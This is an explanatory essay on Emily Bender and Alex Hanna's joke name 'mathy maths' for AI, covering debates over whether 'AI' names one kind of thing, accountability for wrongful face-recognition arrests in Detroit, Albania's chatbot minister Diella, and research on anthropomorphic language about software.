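# "Mathy maths": Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's mocking name for AI

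## What is "mathy maths", and where does the phrase come from?

"Mathy maths" is a joke name for artificial intelligence (AI). Alex Hanna, a sociologist of technology, improvised it in August 2022 on a livestream with the linguist Emily M. Bender, and the two have since used it in place of "AI" and "AIs". Their book *The AI Con* (2025) includes it in a short list of names for readers who want to keep some distance from the word "AI". Bender and Hanna avoid the word because they regard it as a marketing term that companies attach to unrelated products so that buyers will think the products are similar to humans.

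Bender, a professor at the University of Washington, works on computational linguistics, the processing of human language by computer. Hanna is director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and previously worked on Google's Ethical AI team. Neither trained as an AI researcher. Much of their criticism concerns large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these networks on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations. Bender and Hanna also object more broadly to what they call AI hype, meaning inflated claims that make people feel they must buy, fund or adopt AI.

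### The show and the book

Bender and Hanna met online in 2020 and soon wrote academic papers with three other researchers, criticising how the field tests its systems and handles its data. Their group chat continued after the papers were finished. Bender recalled in Tech Policy Press' *Your Guides Through the Hellscape of AI Hype* that they used it to roll their eyes privately at the worst claims they came across.

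In April 2022 Bender and Hanna were discussing with the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell how to respond to long pieces of AI hype. Mitchell suggested doing it in the style of *Mystery Science Theater 3000*, an American television series whose characters watch bad science-fiction films and talk over them. A few months later Bender found a suitable blog post, "Can Machines Learn How to Behave?" by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. It took about an hour to read, and the thought of rebutting it in writing, paragraph by paragraph, exhausted her. She asked in the chat who would give it the Mystery Science Theater treatment. Bender had never watched the series, but Hanna was a fan and volunteered.

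They called their version *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* and expected to need an hour on the streaming site Twitch. The post took three sessions, on 31 August, 6 September and 23 September 2022, and by then they had a series. In "The A.I. Con", an episode of the linguistics podcast *Because Language*, Hanna described the first stream as a mess in which the software failed and they had to change platforms, and Bender advised newcomers not to start with the early episodes. Christie Taylor, a professional producer, joined them, and they began releasing the streams as a podcast in 2023. In late 2024 they wrote their book *The AI Con*, which they said was meant to teach the public and decision-makers to resist hype. The show has continued since the book's publicity ended, and Moon FM's *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* page lists a new episode for 16 November 2026.

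### The first use

Agüera y Arcas had taken the opposite view in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (2022). Writing that spring, he disagreed with people who call machine learning "just statistics" and argued that statistics do amount to understanding "in any falsifiable sense". Building on that view in his blog post, he reasoned that if LLMs can understand concepts, people can share norms and values with them through language, much as people do with one another.

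Bender and Hanna rejected the premise, and as they read they also grew tired of the wording. The phrase came out of that irritation, when Hanna reckoned they had about ten minutes of the first stream left. In the transcript of Bender and Hanna's *Can Machines Learn To Behave?* (2022), Bender is reading out a sentence about endowing "an AI" with values when she stops to complain that "an AI" and "the AIs" sound to her "as if they are like individuals in the world". She finishes the sentence with "one of these things". Hanna, reading next, tries "these machines", then "a mathy model". In Hanna's version, a few lines later, Agüera y Arcas hopes to imbue "mathy math" with values, and in the next paragraph he looks forward to the operating handbooks of tomorrow's "mathy maths".

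Bender picked up the phrase almost at once, correcting herself mid-sentence from "AIs" to "mathy maths". She was objecting to a question in the post about how AIs, their creators and their users should be morally accountable for what they do. She called it a category error to ask how anyone might hold the mathy maths accountable, since in her view only people can be morally accountable, and only to the extent that they have a choice. A customer who has to get past a bank's voice recognition system to reach an account has very little choice, while the people who built the system and the person who decided the bank should install it have a good deal.

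The new name suits this argument well, since nobody is tempted to blame arithmetic. But Bender was already making the argument earlier in the same hour, before Hanna coined the name, when she used the words "category error" about AI value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. The joke gave her a quick way to point out the error.

### The reading rule

At the start of the second session, in part two of Bender and Hanna's *Can Machines Learn To Behave?* (2022), Bender credited Hanna with "a great phrase" and said they would read "a mathy-math" wherever the post had "an AI". The phrase was meant to stop people talking about software as a person. While correcting the automatic subtitles for the first recording, Bender had found that the software usually turned it into a person's name, "Matthew Math". Once, when she spoke too fast, it came out as "vacuum apps", which she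 liked nearly as much because she thinks the systems are empty and also vacuum up data.

The rule soon applied to a sentence by Agüera y Arcas about the history of the field. With the substitution, it said that "today's most powerful mathy maths" belong to the tradition of cybernetics, an older science of control and communication in machines, because they use virtual neurons to learn functions that make predictive models from training data. Bender stopped at "predictive" and asked who had brought that word into the field, where she thought it had been a disaster.

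Hanna at first defended the word "prediction". She said it distinguishes machine learning researchers, who want accuracy on data held back from training, from social scientists, who usually fit a model to explain a correlation. Bender accepted the technical sense but objected that somebody already knows the right labels for the held-back data, so the system is filling in known answers, whereas in ordinary English to predict is to tell the future. Listeners confuse the two senses, so a product said to predict where crime will happen sounds more credible than it should. Hanna had not considered this and agreed.

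The objection is sound, but it doesn't apply to every system. Some systems do forecast things nobody yet knows, such as tomorrow's weather, and "predictive" is the right word for those even when the forecast is wrong. Substituting "mathy maths" for "AI" also did little to prompt the objection, since "predictive" was already in the original sentence and Bender had gone through the whole post some weeks before. At most, replacing one loaded word made Bender and Hanna pay closer attention to the others.

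### From neural networks to everything sold as AI

Bender and Hanna discussed the scope of the phrase within the same hour. The post turned to good old-fashioned AI (GOFAI), the researchers' term for programs that follow handwritten rules and logical statements. This was the main approach for decades before neural networks took over. Bender read the term out as "good old-fashioned mathy math" and then wondered whether it qualified. Hanna suggested keeping the name for neural networks, and added that she also liked it for the plural "AIs". Bender agreed. The plural matters because the original complaint was about "AI" as a countable noun. "The AIs" suggests a crowd of separate beings, which "AI" as the name of a research field does not.

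Bender and Hanna did not always keep to the narrower meaning. Hanna had already applied the phrase to some calculus on a blackboard in a photograph of Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. Shortly after agreeing to narrow it, she said it was "sort of like" the philosopher Leibniz's hope that people would one day settle disputes by calculation. In the third session, Bender came closer to their definition when she mocked the idea of a self-driving car with a "mathy math" developed enough to understand spoken instructions on how to behave (Bender and Hanna, 2022). DAIR, which hosts the videos, tagged all three with "mathy math".

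*The AI Con* drops the restriction. On page 5, Bender and Hanna explain that they will use "AI" for whatever is sold under that name, and that readers should imagine scare quotes around it each time or, if they prefer, substitute a ridiculous phrase. "Mathy maths" is the first of the favourites they list. It can now stand for a tool that helps a court set bail, film recommendations on Netflix, or a product they suspect is a fancy wrapper around some spreadsheets.

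The phrase became less accurate as its use widened. It is a rude but fair description of a neural network, which consists of a great many numbers that a computer multiplies and adds. But a vendor may also sell a handwritten list of rules for deciding who receives a benefit as AI, and the phrase describes that poorly. In its wider use, the phrase applies to anything labelled AI, however it works, and this is the use that matches the book's claim about marketing.

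### The other names on the list

"A racist pile of linear algebra", "stochastic parrots" and SALAMI appear beside "mathy maths" on page 5. They all have different origins, and one is obscure.

Bender and Hanna do not say who coined "a racist pile of linear algebra". The second half may come from a 2017 strip in Randall Munroe's webcomic *xkcd*, though this is a guess based on the shared wording. In the strip, a stick figure stands on a heap-shaped machine learning system and explains that you pour data into a big pile of linear algebra and stir until the answers look right. The strip became a common joke among programmers. Dartmouth's *This is Your Machine Learning System?*, an entry in a folklore collection, records a meme with the strip's opening line from a computer science student in March 2020. The word "racist" adds a separate charge about what the systems do to people. In the same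 chapter, Bender and Hanna describe Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff, two Black residents of Detroit whom police arrested after facial recognition software wrongly matched them to footage of a crime.

"Stochastic parrots" is Bender's own phrase, from the 2021 paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which she wrote with Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The last is a pen name of Margaret Mitchell, who later suggested the show's format. The label refers to language models that string together word forms without reference to meaning, so Bender and Hanna use it only for LLMs.

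Of these names, SALAMI was the first proposed as a replacement for "AI". In November 2019, Stefano Quintarelli, an Italian internet entrepreneur and former member of parliament, suggested that people forget the term "AI" and speak of Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences. Within about a day, Giacomo (2019), a subscriber to an Italian mailing list where Quintarelli had posted the idea, replied that he liked it but found "Learning" still too human. He added that the systems were not algorithms but real software, bugs included. He suggested "Systems Aiming to Likely Approximations through Mechanical Inferences", which kept the acronym. The exchange shows how hard it is to write a neutral name, since even a satirical one meant to avoid suggesting a mind contained the mental verb "learning".

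### A joke with a claim inside it

None of this defines "mathy maths". Bender and Hanna call such phrases ridiculous, offer them as an optional aid to critical distance, and keep writing "AI" through the rest of their book. For serious use, they recommend "automation", together with a statement of what is being automated. They also call LLM chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines", which is unflattering but descriptive. Bender explained that name on Because Language by saying that a language model is a model of how word forms are distributed in text, and that a chatbot uses it repeatedly to predict a likely next word. "Mathy maths" does not explain how any system works.

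A better objection to the phrase than its imprecision is that it presupposes a contested view, which is a move Bender herself criticised in the first episode. Agüera y Arcas had written of "AI denialism", and Bender, a linguist, pointed out that calling people denialists assumes there is a truth for them to deny, and that a listener who doesn't challenge the assumption has gone along with it. Anyone who laughs at "mathy maths" has likewise accepted, for the moment, that there is nothing in the machine except mathematics of no great interest, which is close to the "just statistics" view that Agüera y Arcas had set out to refute. The joke makes that view vivid but gives no reason to hold it.

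### Why ridicule, and how reviewers took it

Bender and Hanna use mockery partly in self-defence. Their criticism of popular technology and its leaders drew hostile replies, some of them racist or sexist, and making fun of the hype with friends kept them going. They also think argument works better with mockery than alone. In the preface to *The AI Con*, they compare their criticisms to needles for popping hype, made strong by linguistic and sociological analysis and sharp by humour. *Ridicule as Praxis*, a 404 Media podcast interview with them, took its title from this idea and presented ridicule as a way to keep technology companies' claims in check.

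The first episode has a good example of the method. Agüera y Arcas had listed modelling "people's states of mind" among the things AI could do. Hanna's first response was "what the hell?" Then Bender opened the footnote, which led to a paper in which researchers had people label sentences from Korean diaries by whether the writer took another person's perspective, then trained a small language model to reproduce the labels. Sorting sentences into human-made classes is very different from working out what someone else is thinking, and by Bender's account the model was not especially good at the sorting. This problem with the citation doesn't depend on the mockery. Both hosts also said they were criticising the ideas and not the man, and they mostly kept to that, though they wondered aloud how a Google vice president finds the time to write so much.

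Reviewers on the whole enjoyed the tone. In extracts on the *Reviews* page of the book's website, the *Los Angeles Review of Books* attributes much of *The AI Con*'s force to a manner "both straightforward and sharply comical", *The Guardian* finds Bender and Hanna "refreshingly sarcastic", and *Nature* credits them with "a humorous but critical eye". A publicity page will naturally leave out anyone who found the sarcasm tiresome, but two of the extracts still hint at limits. *Publishers Weekly* expected AI sceptics to find plenty of fodder in the book, which is not the same as expecting it to persuade others. *New Scientist* thought that many of the arguments about social harm hold even for a reader who suspects that the systems are "more powerful than they suggest", which leaves room to doubt Bender and Hanna's low estimate of the technology.

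Walters (2025), in *The ouroboros of hype*, a review for the design magazine *Eye*, traced the book's "rollicking tone" to the podcast. He observed that Bender and Hanna take machine learning seriously but not its bosses. He also listed "mathy maths", with an exclamation mark, as one of their suggested substitutes for "AI". *Library Journal* used the phrase in its own description of the subject, writing of "mathy maths" AI applications, but kept the quotation marks and the term "AI".

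## Does "AI" name one kind of thing, and what does the word hide?

Bender and Hanna object to the word "AI" because companies apply it to technologies that have little in common. They argue that the shared name leads people to credit each technology with the abilities of the others, especially the fluency of chatbots. In their view, people who picture a single intelligent thing at work are then less likely to ask who built a particular system, who chose to use it and whether it does its job.

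### A name from a funding proposal

The computer scientist John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 grant proposal for a two-month project at Dartmouth College the following summer. He wrote it with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon. Their topics included programming languages, computational complexity, artificial neural networks and machines that improve themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for an Oxford encyclopedia, Bender (2026) argues that the term was marketing from the start. In her account, McCarthy's group needed a name for a varied set of problems that would appeal to a funder and set their work apart from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics. In an interview for KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, she said that people have used the term ever since to sell "some magic do-everything technology", at first for research grants, then for defence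 money and now largely for venture capital.

McCarthy and his colleagues did propose a unifying idea, conjecturing that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Bender objects that calling this a conjecture let them avoid supporting it or defining "learning" and "intelligence". But research proposals normally contain unproved conjectures, and many fields are named after a goal. Cancer research, for example, includes surgery, genetics and statistics, and its name doesn't mislead people. "AI" differs because companies also use the name for finished products, where it can suggest that someone has already reached the goal.

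The later history of the label supports Bender and Hanna better than its origin does. Funding for AI research collapsed after official reports in the United States in 1966 and Britain in 1973 found much enthusiasm and poor results. During these "AI winters", researchers kept working on speech, translation and images, often without mentioning AI. Bender and Hanna point out that companies selling speech synthesis, machine translation or robotics avoided the label too. That changed in the 2010s, when deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, became practical and attracted investors' interest. In December 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students sold their company, which had no product, to Google at auction for $44 million.

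But the company did have a paper showing that deep learning worked. Deep learning soon improved image recognition, speech recognition and translation, so these products had more in common than before. Companies had a technical reason, as well as a commercial one, to bring back a shared name.

### Five kinds of automation

For today's products, Bender and Hanna set the name aside and sort by the task that somebody has automated:

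- **Decisions:** a bank's system approves or refuses a loan.
- **Classification:** police software compares a frame of security footage with a database of driving-licence photographs.
- **Recommendation:** a social media site chooses the order of posts in a user's feed.
- **Transcription and translation:** a roadside camera system reads number plates, or a program turns French into English.
- **Text and image generation:** ChatGPT produces a letter from a short written request.

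A buyer would have to check each of these differently. Counting misread characters is a fair test of the number-plate reader, but an error count can't settle whether a bank should use a machine to refuse loans. The kinds also overlap in practice, as when police treat a classification as grounds for an arrest.

### Borrowed credibility

Bender and Hanna argue that if people think of a photo-sharpening tool and a chatbot as the same kind of thing, both seem more intelligent than either would alone. People then become more willing to let software decide who gets social benefits. The chatbot contributes most to this effect because its fluent language makes it hard not to imagine a mind behind it.

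Suppose local councillors who have used ChatGPT and been impressed by it are choosing a system to score benefit claims for likely fraud. If the vendor calls the system AI, they may assume it is about as capable as ChatGPT, although it could be a formula with a dozen inputs. They can't judge whether its scores are right from what they have seen ChatGPT do. Bender compares ChatGPT to a parlour trick and says salespeople use the impression it makes to sell other systems.

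Her evidence for it is indirect. She cites figures showing that global investment in AI reached $252.3 billion in 2024 and that AI companies took 64% of the money that went to American start-ups in the first half of 2025, so the label is plainly worth having. She also cites a 2022 paper by Deborah Raji and colleagues, who found that most work on AI, including proposed regulation, assumes that the systems function as their makers claim. Raji's group then reviewed a database of documented failures and found systems that attempted impossible tasks, had engineering faults or broke down in ordinary use.

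Those findings give a council good reason to demand tests, but they don't show that a chatbot's fluency raises anyone's trust in a benefits score. The shared name could also lower trust. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing court cases may come to distrust the "AI" that predicts protein shapes, even though there is better reason to trust it.

### Two arrests in Detroit

Bender and Hanna also charge that talk of "AI" hides particular harms and the people responsible for them. For example, one could summarize the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in January 2020 as "An AI mistook an innocent man for a thief." That summary is accurate, but it leaves out nearly everyone responsible.

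Kashmir Hill's 2020 report in *The New York Times* gives a fuller account. In 2018 someone stole watches from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police ran a frame of the security video through face-matching software from DataWorks Plus, a South Carolina company, with components from NEC and Rank One Computing. The software searched for similar faces in a database, which Bender and Hanna put at 49 million photographs, and one result was Williams's driving-licence picture. Detroit police then put his photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who had watched the video but not witnessed the theft. She picked him out. Officers arrested him in front of his two young daughters, and detectives did not acknowledge the mistake until he held the printed frame next to his face.

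People could have stopped this at several points. The software supplied a lead, but the detectives treated it as an identification. It would have helped if a detective had compared the two pictures before the arrest, and better software might have helped too. Someone who reads just the short account will conclude only that Detroit needed better software.

In February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff after another false match and held her for eleven hours. She was eight months pregnant and began having contractions in custody. The footage showed a person who was not visibly pregnant stealing a car, a difference the police could have seen for themselves. The police are responsible for the arrest, but a company that sells face matching is also responsible for knowing whose faces it gets wrong. Williams and Woodruff are both Black, as are most of the people in the known cases of false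 matches, according to Bender and Hanna.

Bender explains how responsibility gets lost using four causes that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified in 1996. Many people have a hand in making, buying and using a system, as they did in Michigan. Makers use software licences to deny liability. People accept bugs as normal. They also blame the computer, because it is the nearest cause of the trouble. Nissenbaum was writing about software in general, long before anyone sold face matching to the Detroit police as AI. Dropping the word might weaken the habit of blaming the computer, but it would not change the other three causes.

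Naming only the person closest to the machine is not enough either. Madeleine Clare Elish, whose work Bender also cites, compares such people to the crumple zone of a car, the part that takes the impact in a crash. A safety driver in a self-driving car test may take all the blame for a failure and so protect the company that designed the car. An account of the Williams case that named only the detective would protect DataWorks Plus in the same way.

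### Changing the wording

In March 2022, five months before Hanna came up with "mathy maths", Emily Tucker, the director of Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology, announced that the centre would stop using the terms "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning" in its work. Its staff would instead explain how a technology works as specifically as they could, and say when corporate or government secrecy kept them from finding out. They would also name the companies behind the technology and attribute actions to the people who build and use it.

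Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary from May, asks lawmakers for similar precision. A policy that reads "AI makes a decision" blurs the difference between producing an output and deciding to act on it, so the commentary would reserve "decide" for the person or institution that acts. Instead of "AI verifies identity", a rule would name the contractor deploying the face-matching algorithm, the developer who trained it, the training data and the thresholds for its use. A Detroit rule written this way would have had to specify how close a match must be before police could use it. In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) likewise want people to talk about chatbots as products. Their organisation has drafted a bill that would make developers liable for harm.

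These proposals are sensible, and most of them do not require anyone to give up the word "AI". Brookings uses it throughout, and Georgetown's staff could have kept all their other promises while still saying "AI". The benefit comes from the added names and details. Brookings expects even these to help only at the margin, because companies would still have more information and power than the public.

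### A chatbot in the cabinet

Albania has gone further than most governments in presenting software as an officeholder. In January 2025 it launched a chatbot called Diella to help people use public services online. The National Agency for the Information Society built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026). That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama made it a minister. Reuters reported in *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption* (2025) that Diella would manage and award all public tenders.

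About a week later the government had its avatar deliver a speech to parliament. Semini (2025) reported in *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* that the speech included the argument that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj disagreed. He told the German broadcaster DW that a minister is accountable to citizens, which no algorithm can be. The government had released no details of Diella's training data, its code or the people supervising it.

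In Bender's view, awarding a tender is either a fully mechanical process, which a computer can do, or one that takes judgement, in which case officials who accept the computer's answer are shirking a duty. She thinks the second is far more likely. A middle course is to have software check bids for missing papers or odd prices, and have an official make the award and answer for it.

Diella's role now sounds closer to that, though it remains vague. By August 2026, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported only that Diella would "eventually" help monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders, and that the government had not fully explained how this would work. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told DW that there was no public evidence that the chatbot had become an autonomous decision-maker. Rama still presents it as a success. According to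 Zëri's *Rama* (2026), he told the UN General Assembly in September that his government had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable. In 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, which was online by mid-November, the "virtual minister" introduces a new system of centralised procurement in a video message, a much smaller role than awarding every contract.

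Prosecutors are investigating the agency that built Diella. They accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, some of them in cash hidden in wine boxes. IntelliNews reported in August that the director and deputy director faced charges but nobody had been indicted, and that Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) noted the irony on the minister's first anniversary. Anila Bisha, the actor behind Diella's face, took the government to court, alleging that it had used her face and voice without permission. The government denies this.

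This fits Bender's point about accountability, but the word "minister" is more misleading here than the word "AI". A minister is someone parliament can question and dismiss. If Rama had called his cabinet appointee "mathy maths" instead of AI, Albanians would still have had to ask which official is responsible for a bad contract.

### Can anyone define "AI"?

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, rejects this whole argument in *"The AI Con" Con*. He replies that almost no word has a precise definition, and that "a computer that performs cognitive tasks similar to those of humans" is a pretty good definition of AI. He adds that people know things even though philosophers have never agreed on a definition of knowledge.

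Adelstein is right that a vague word can be useful. But his definition includes pocket calculators, since arithmetic is a cognitive task that people perform. Bender and Hanna had already noted that nobody sells calculators as AI, though they are far better than people at arithmetic. They think sellers call a product AI when they gain from comparing it to humans, and a dictionary definition doesn't address that complaint. Adelstein also says they propose "a racist pile of linear algebra" as a better term, but in the book it is only a joke.

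Bender also objects to definitions that rely on human intelligence, because she considers intelligence an ill-defined concept with roots in race science. Adelstein answers that the origin of an idea tells you little about its merits, and his argument is the stronger one on that point. But his definition leaves open another question she raises, which is whether a system counts as AI when it can do one thing that only people could do before, or only when it can do everything people can.

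Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who have also criticised AI hype, try to define AI more carefully in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*. Their three criteria, which Bender quotes, are whether the task takes a person creative effort or training, whether the system's behaviour emerged from examples or a search instead of a developer's explicit instructions, and whether the system acts with some autonomy and adapts to its surroundings. In an essay the same year, Ali Alkhatib replied that AI shouldn't be defined by technical details. He defined it as "an ideological project to shift authority and autonomy away from individuals" and towards centralised power.

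The two definitions pick out different things. A handwritten list of rules for refusing benefits fails Narayanan and Kapoor's test about emergent behaviour. Alkhatib's definition can include it, since the claimant loses just as much say as if a neural network had made the refusal. A program that predicts protein shapes easily passes Narayanan and Kapoor's test, but it is hard to see whose authority it takes away. Alkhatib's definition draws attention to the person affected, but it is poor for research because it makes disempowerment part of what "AI" means, so nobody could ever find that an AI system had left people with more control.

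The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines AI broadly, as machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Within this definition, the Act regulates systems according to their use. It bans some practices and classes others as high-risk, including assessing whether people qualify for public benefits. It also gives separate duties to the "provider" that develops a system and the "deployer" that uses it, so a law can use a broad term and still assign responsibility. But the Act excludes software that only carries out rules people wrote. A council could therefore avoid the Act by using such software to refuse the same claimants an AI system would have refused, whereas a law about "automation" would cover both systems.

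The software developer Simon Willison defended the word in a January 2024 blog post, "It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence". He argued that researchers have used the term since the 1950s and the public knows roughly what it refers to, so quarrelling over it takes time away from discussing what the tools can do and what could go wrong. Anyone who follows Georgetown's example and avoids the word will also have a harder time reaching the people they most need to reach, because those people are looking for information about "AI".

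### Models that do many jobs

In January 2026 Bender went beyond saying that the label covers different things. She wrote that if one technology could fold proteins, play chess, translate and answer questions, it would look like something that learns flexibly, but that "these are all separate systems" and all of them "purpose-built". This is true of many of her examples. The program that predicts protein shapes cannot translate a letter, and a traditional chess program can only play chess.

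Bender accepts that one kind of algorithm can serve many tasks, but she holds that any system trained on a specific task is specialised for that task. That was already wrong about LLMs when she wrote it. The same trained model can translate a contract, write a computer program and answer questions about either, without engineers rebuilding it between tasks. Her description fits the translation software of the 1990s better than a model trained on almost every sort of text.

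Translations, programs and legal arguments are all text, so even if Bender replied that an LLM has the single purpose of producing text, that purpose would hardly limit what it can do. The claim that AI is a collection of unrelated, single-purpose tools is therefore true of only some of what companies sell as AI, because some of it is one model doing many jobs.

The argument about borrowed credibility still holds after this correction, and may even be stronger. A chatbot's good translation of a contract is no evidence that a benefits formula is fair, and the more the best models can do, the more a vendor gains by calling something much simpler "AI" too. Diella is a harder case because it was built with OpenAI's technology, so it really is related to those models. Even so, Albanians can't infer from a model's skill at answering questions about public services how well it would judge a bid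 to build a road.

### Is "mathy maths" any better?

"Mathy maths" is also an umbrella term. *The AI Con* uses it broadly enough to cover the loan system, the number-plate reader and ChatGPT, and it blurs the differences among them just as "AI" does. "Mathy maths mistook an innocent man for a thief" still leaves out DataWorks Plus and the Detroit police, as the original sentence did. The phrase also doesn't distinguish general-purpose models from single-purpose tools, which by late 2026 is one of the first things a buyer would want to know.

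"Mathy maths" has an advantage over "AI" in a sales pitch. Councillors offered "mathy maths" for scoring benefit claims would not be swayed by their memories of ChatGPT, and they might ask what the maths was. But mathematics can also impress people. Bender and Hanna complain that "p(doom)", shorthand for the probability that AI will destroy humanity, sounds like a sophisticated measurement partly because of its "mathy-looking format". A benefits office that dropped the joke and called its scores mathematical could make them sound more impartial than they are.

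Bender and Hanna's serious suggestion, "automation", is nearly as broad, but it more naturally leads people to ask what somebody has automated. In Williams's case, it was a search for similar faces, while the police still made the arrest.

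## Does the word "AI" make people see a mind, and does other wording help?

Bender and Hanna think the name "AI" makes people more likely to see a mind in software. People could also get that impression from the way a company describes its product, or from the text a chatbot produces. Bender's explanation is mostly about the text, which would be the same if the chatbot were called "mathy maths".

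### Imagining an author

Bender argues from research in linguistics that readers work out what a writer must have meant by choosing particular words, rather than simply taking a meaning out of the words themselves. To do this, they consider what they believe about the writer, what they and the writer both know, and what the writer probably assumes about the audience. For example, a note on an office door that reads "Back in five minutes" is little use to a visitor who doesn't think about who put it there and when. Readers therefore have to imagine a mind behind a text to make sense of it, and they do so without deciding to. Bender thinks they do the same with a chatbot's text and imagine a mind that isn't there.

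Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran into this problem with ELIZA, a chatbot he described in 1966. ELIZA followed simple rules. Some swapped "I" and "you" and turned a statement into a question, so a user who typed "You hate me" might get back "What makes you think I hate you?" Others looked for a keyword such as "everybody", which could trigger the stock question "Who in particular are you thinking of?" Most conversations would soon reveal that a program had no knowledge of the world, so in ELIZA's best-known version Weizenbaum had it imitate a Rogerian psychotherapist, whose patients expect to hear their own statements turned back into questions.

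Weizenbaum thought anyone who saw the rules would realise the program understood nothing. But his secretary asked him to leave the room so he wouldn't see her conversations with it, and some psychologists were excited about using it to bring therapy to more people. Researchers now use the term "ELIZA effect" for people's tendency to attribute understanding to a program that produces fluent language.

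The two stories are weaker evidence than their fame suggests. The secretary may have wanted privacy for the same reason people hide their diaries, without believing that ELIZA understood her. The psychologists may have thought ELIZA would help patients even though it understood nothing.

Later experiments give firmer evidence that people respond socially to machines. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 experiment in which children aged seven to nine, doing a simple visual task, tended to repeat wrong answers that a group of robots all gave. The paper, which Bender co-wrote, treats this as a matter of design, which includes a robot's body and a chatbot's use of "I", and distinguishes design from description, meaning what journalists, politicians and advertisers write about a product. ELIZA's users were reacting to its design, and a different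 word for the technology would not have changed that.

Bender holds that LLMs are essentially like ELIZA because they too only manipulate the forms of words. Others dispute this, but the ELIZA effect doesn't depend on who is right. If people imagine a mind behind any fluent text, their feeling that a chatbot understands them is poor evidence of whether it does.

### Wishful mnemonics

Researchers can also mislead themselves through the names they choose. Programmers give each part of a program a name, or mnemonic, to remind them what it is for. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers were choosing "wishful mnemonics", names for abilities they only hoped their programs had. He argued that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what they were supposed to show, and "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself".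 McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" and then seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it carried out some part of understanding.

Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, quote this passage to support their own advice on wording, but they go further than McDermott. He wrote that such a researcher is begging the question "until proven innocent", which implies that a program could earn the name. Bender and Inie write that even flawless performance of a task people associate with intelligence doesn't make a system intelligent. "Mathy maths" also differs from McDermott's "G0034", which means nothing and so leaves open whether a program is intelligent, while the joke hints that it isn't.

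Today's researchers have their own versions of "UNDERSTAND", including "chain of thought", "introspection" and "agent". Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni call such terms strategically polysemous, in an abstract reprinted in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026). They mean that each term has both a narrow technical definition and a broader human meaning, and that people continue to use both. A researcher can defend "hallucination" as the technical term for fluent but false output, while a newspaper reader pictures a machine seeing things that aren't there.

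Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how common humanizing language is in computer science. They collected more than 200,000 abstracts from January 2023 to December 2024 and analysed the 158,847 that mention a "system", "network" or "model". They hid that word in each sentence and used a small language model to estimate how likely "he" or "she" was to fill the gap, compared with "it". Each sentence's score is the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, so a score above zero means a human pronoun is more likely than "it". They counted an abstract as humanizing if any sentence scored above zero.

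By this count, the share of humanizing abstracts rose from 34% to 40% in two years. Among papers about LLMs, it rose from over 40% to 48%. The exact levels are doubtful because the scale on the chart of the same trend only runs from 12% to 30%, but the chart also shows a rise. In an older archive of papers on language technology, the share rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022.

None of this shows that computer scientists believe their programs have minds. In the older archive, papers on ethics had one of the highest rates of humanizing language, and their authors include some of the people most worried about it. Ibrahim and Cheng are more concerned about what the language leads researchers to overlook. "Reasoning" suggests a person thinking in sentences, and researchers who had models write out their steps in words got better results on hard problems. But others have since had models work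 on such problems in their internal numerical states, without putting each step into words. Ibrahim and Cheng think the human comparison helped the field but now takes up too much of its attention.

### An experiment with imaginary products

Bender and Inie also say that humanizing descriptions make the public trust products too much. In a 2024 paper with Stefania Druga and Peter Zukerman, they tested this directly and mostly did not find the effect.

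They invented sixteen products and arranged them in eight pairs of the same general type, such as two drones or two shopping apps. For each product they wrote a humanized pitch and a plain one, both under 80 words. In the humanized pitch for re-Commender, a restaurant app, the app "understands" users' tastes and "remembers" their ratings. In the plain pitch it "creates a model" of their tastes and "stores" the ratings. The humanized pitches used four kinds of wording:

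- **Cognition:** an app understands, knows or remembers.
- **Agency:** a self-driving truck "chooses" its route.
- **Biological metaphor:** software for juries has a "brain" with "digital neurons".
- **Communication:** a language-learning app "tells" users how accurate their speech is.

Every participant saw all eight pairs of products. In each pair, one product had its humanized pitch and the other its plain pitch, arranged at random. Participants had to choose between the two products on one or both of two questions: which they would be more likely to trust for their own use, and which would give its users better output. In Study 1, 333 people answered both questions. In Study 2, 307 people answered only the trust question and 314 only the output question, for 954 participants in all. The researchers also moved each kind of wording to different products between the studies.

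Across the two studies, people chose the humanized product 51% of the time on each question. This was not statistically different from the roughly 50% expected if the wording made no difference.

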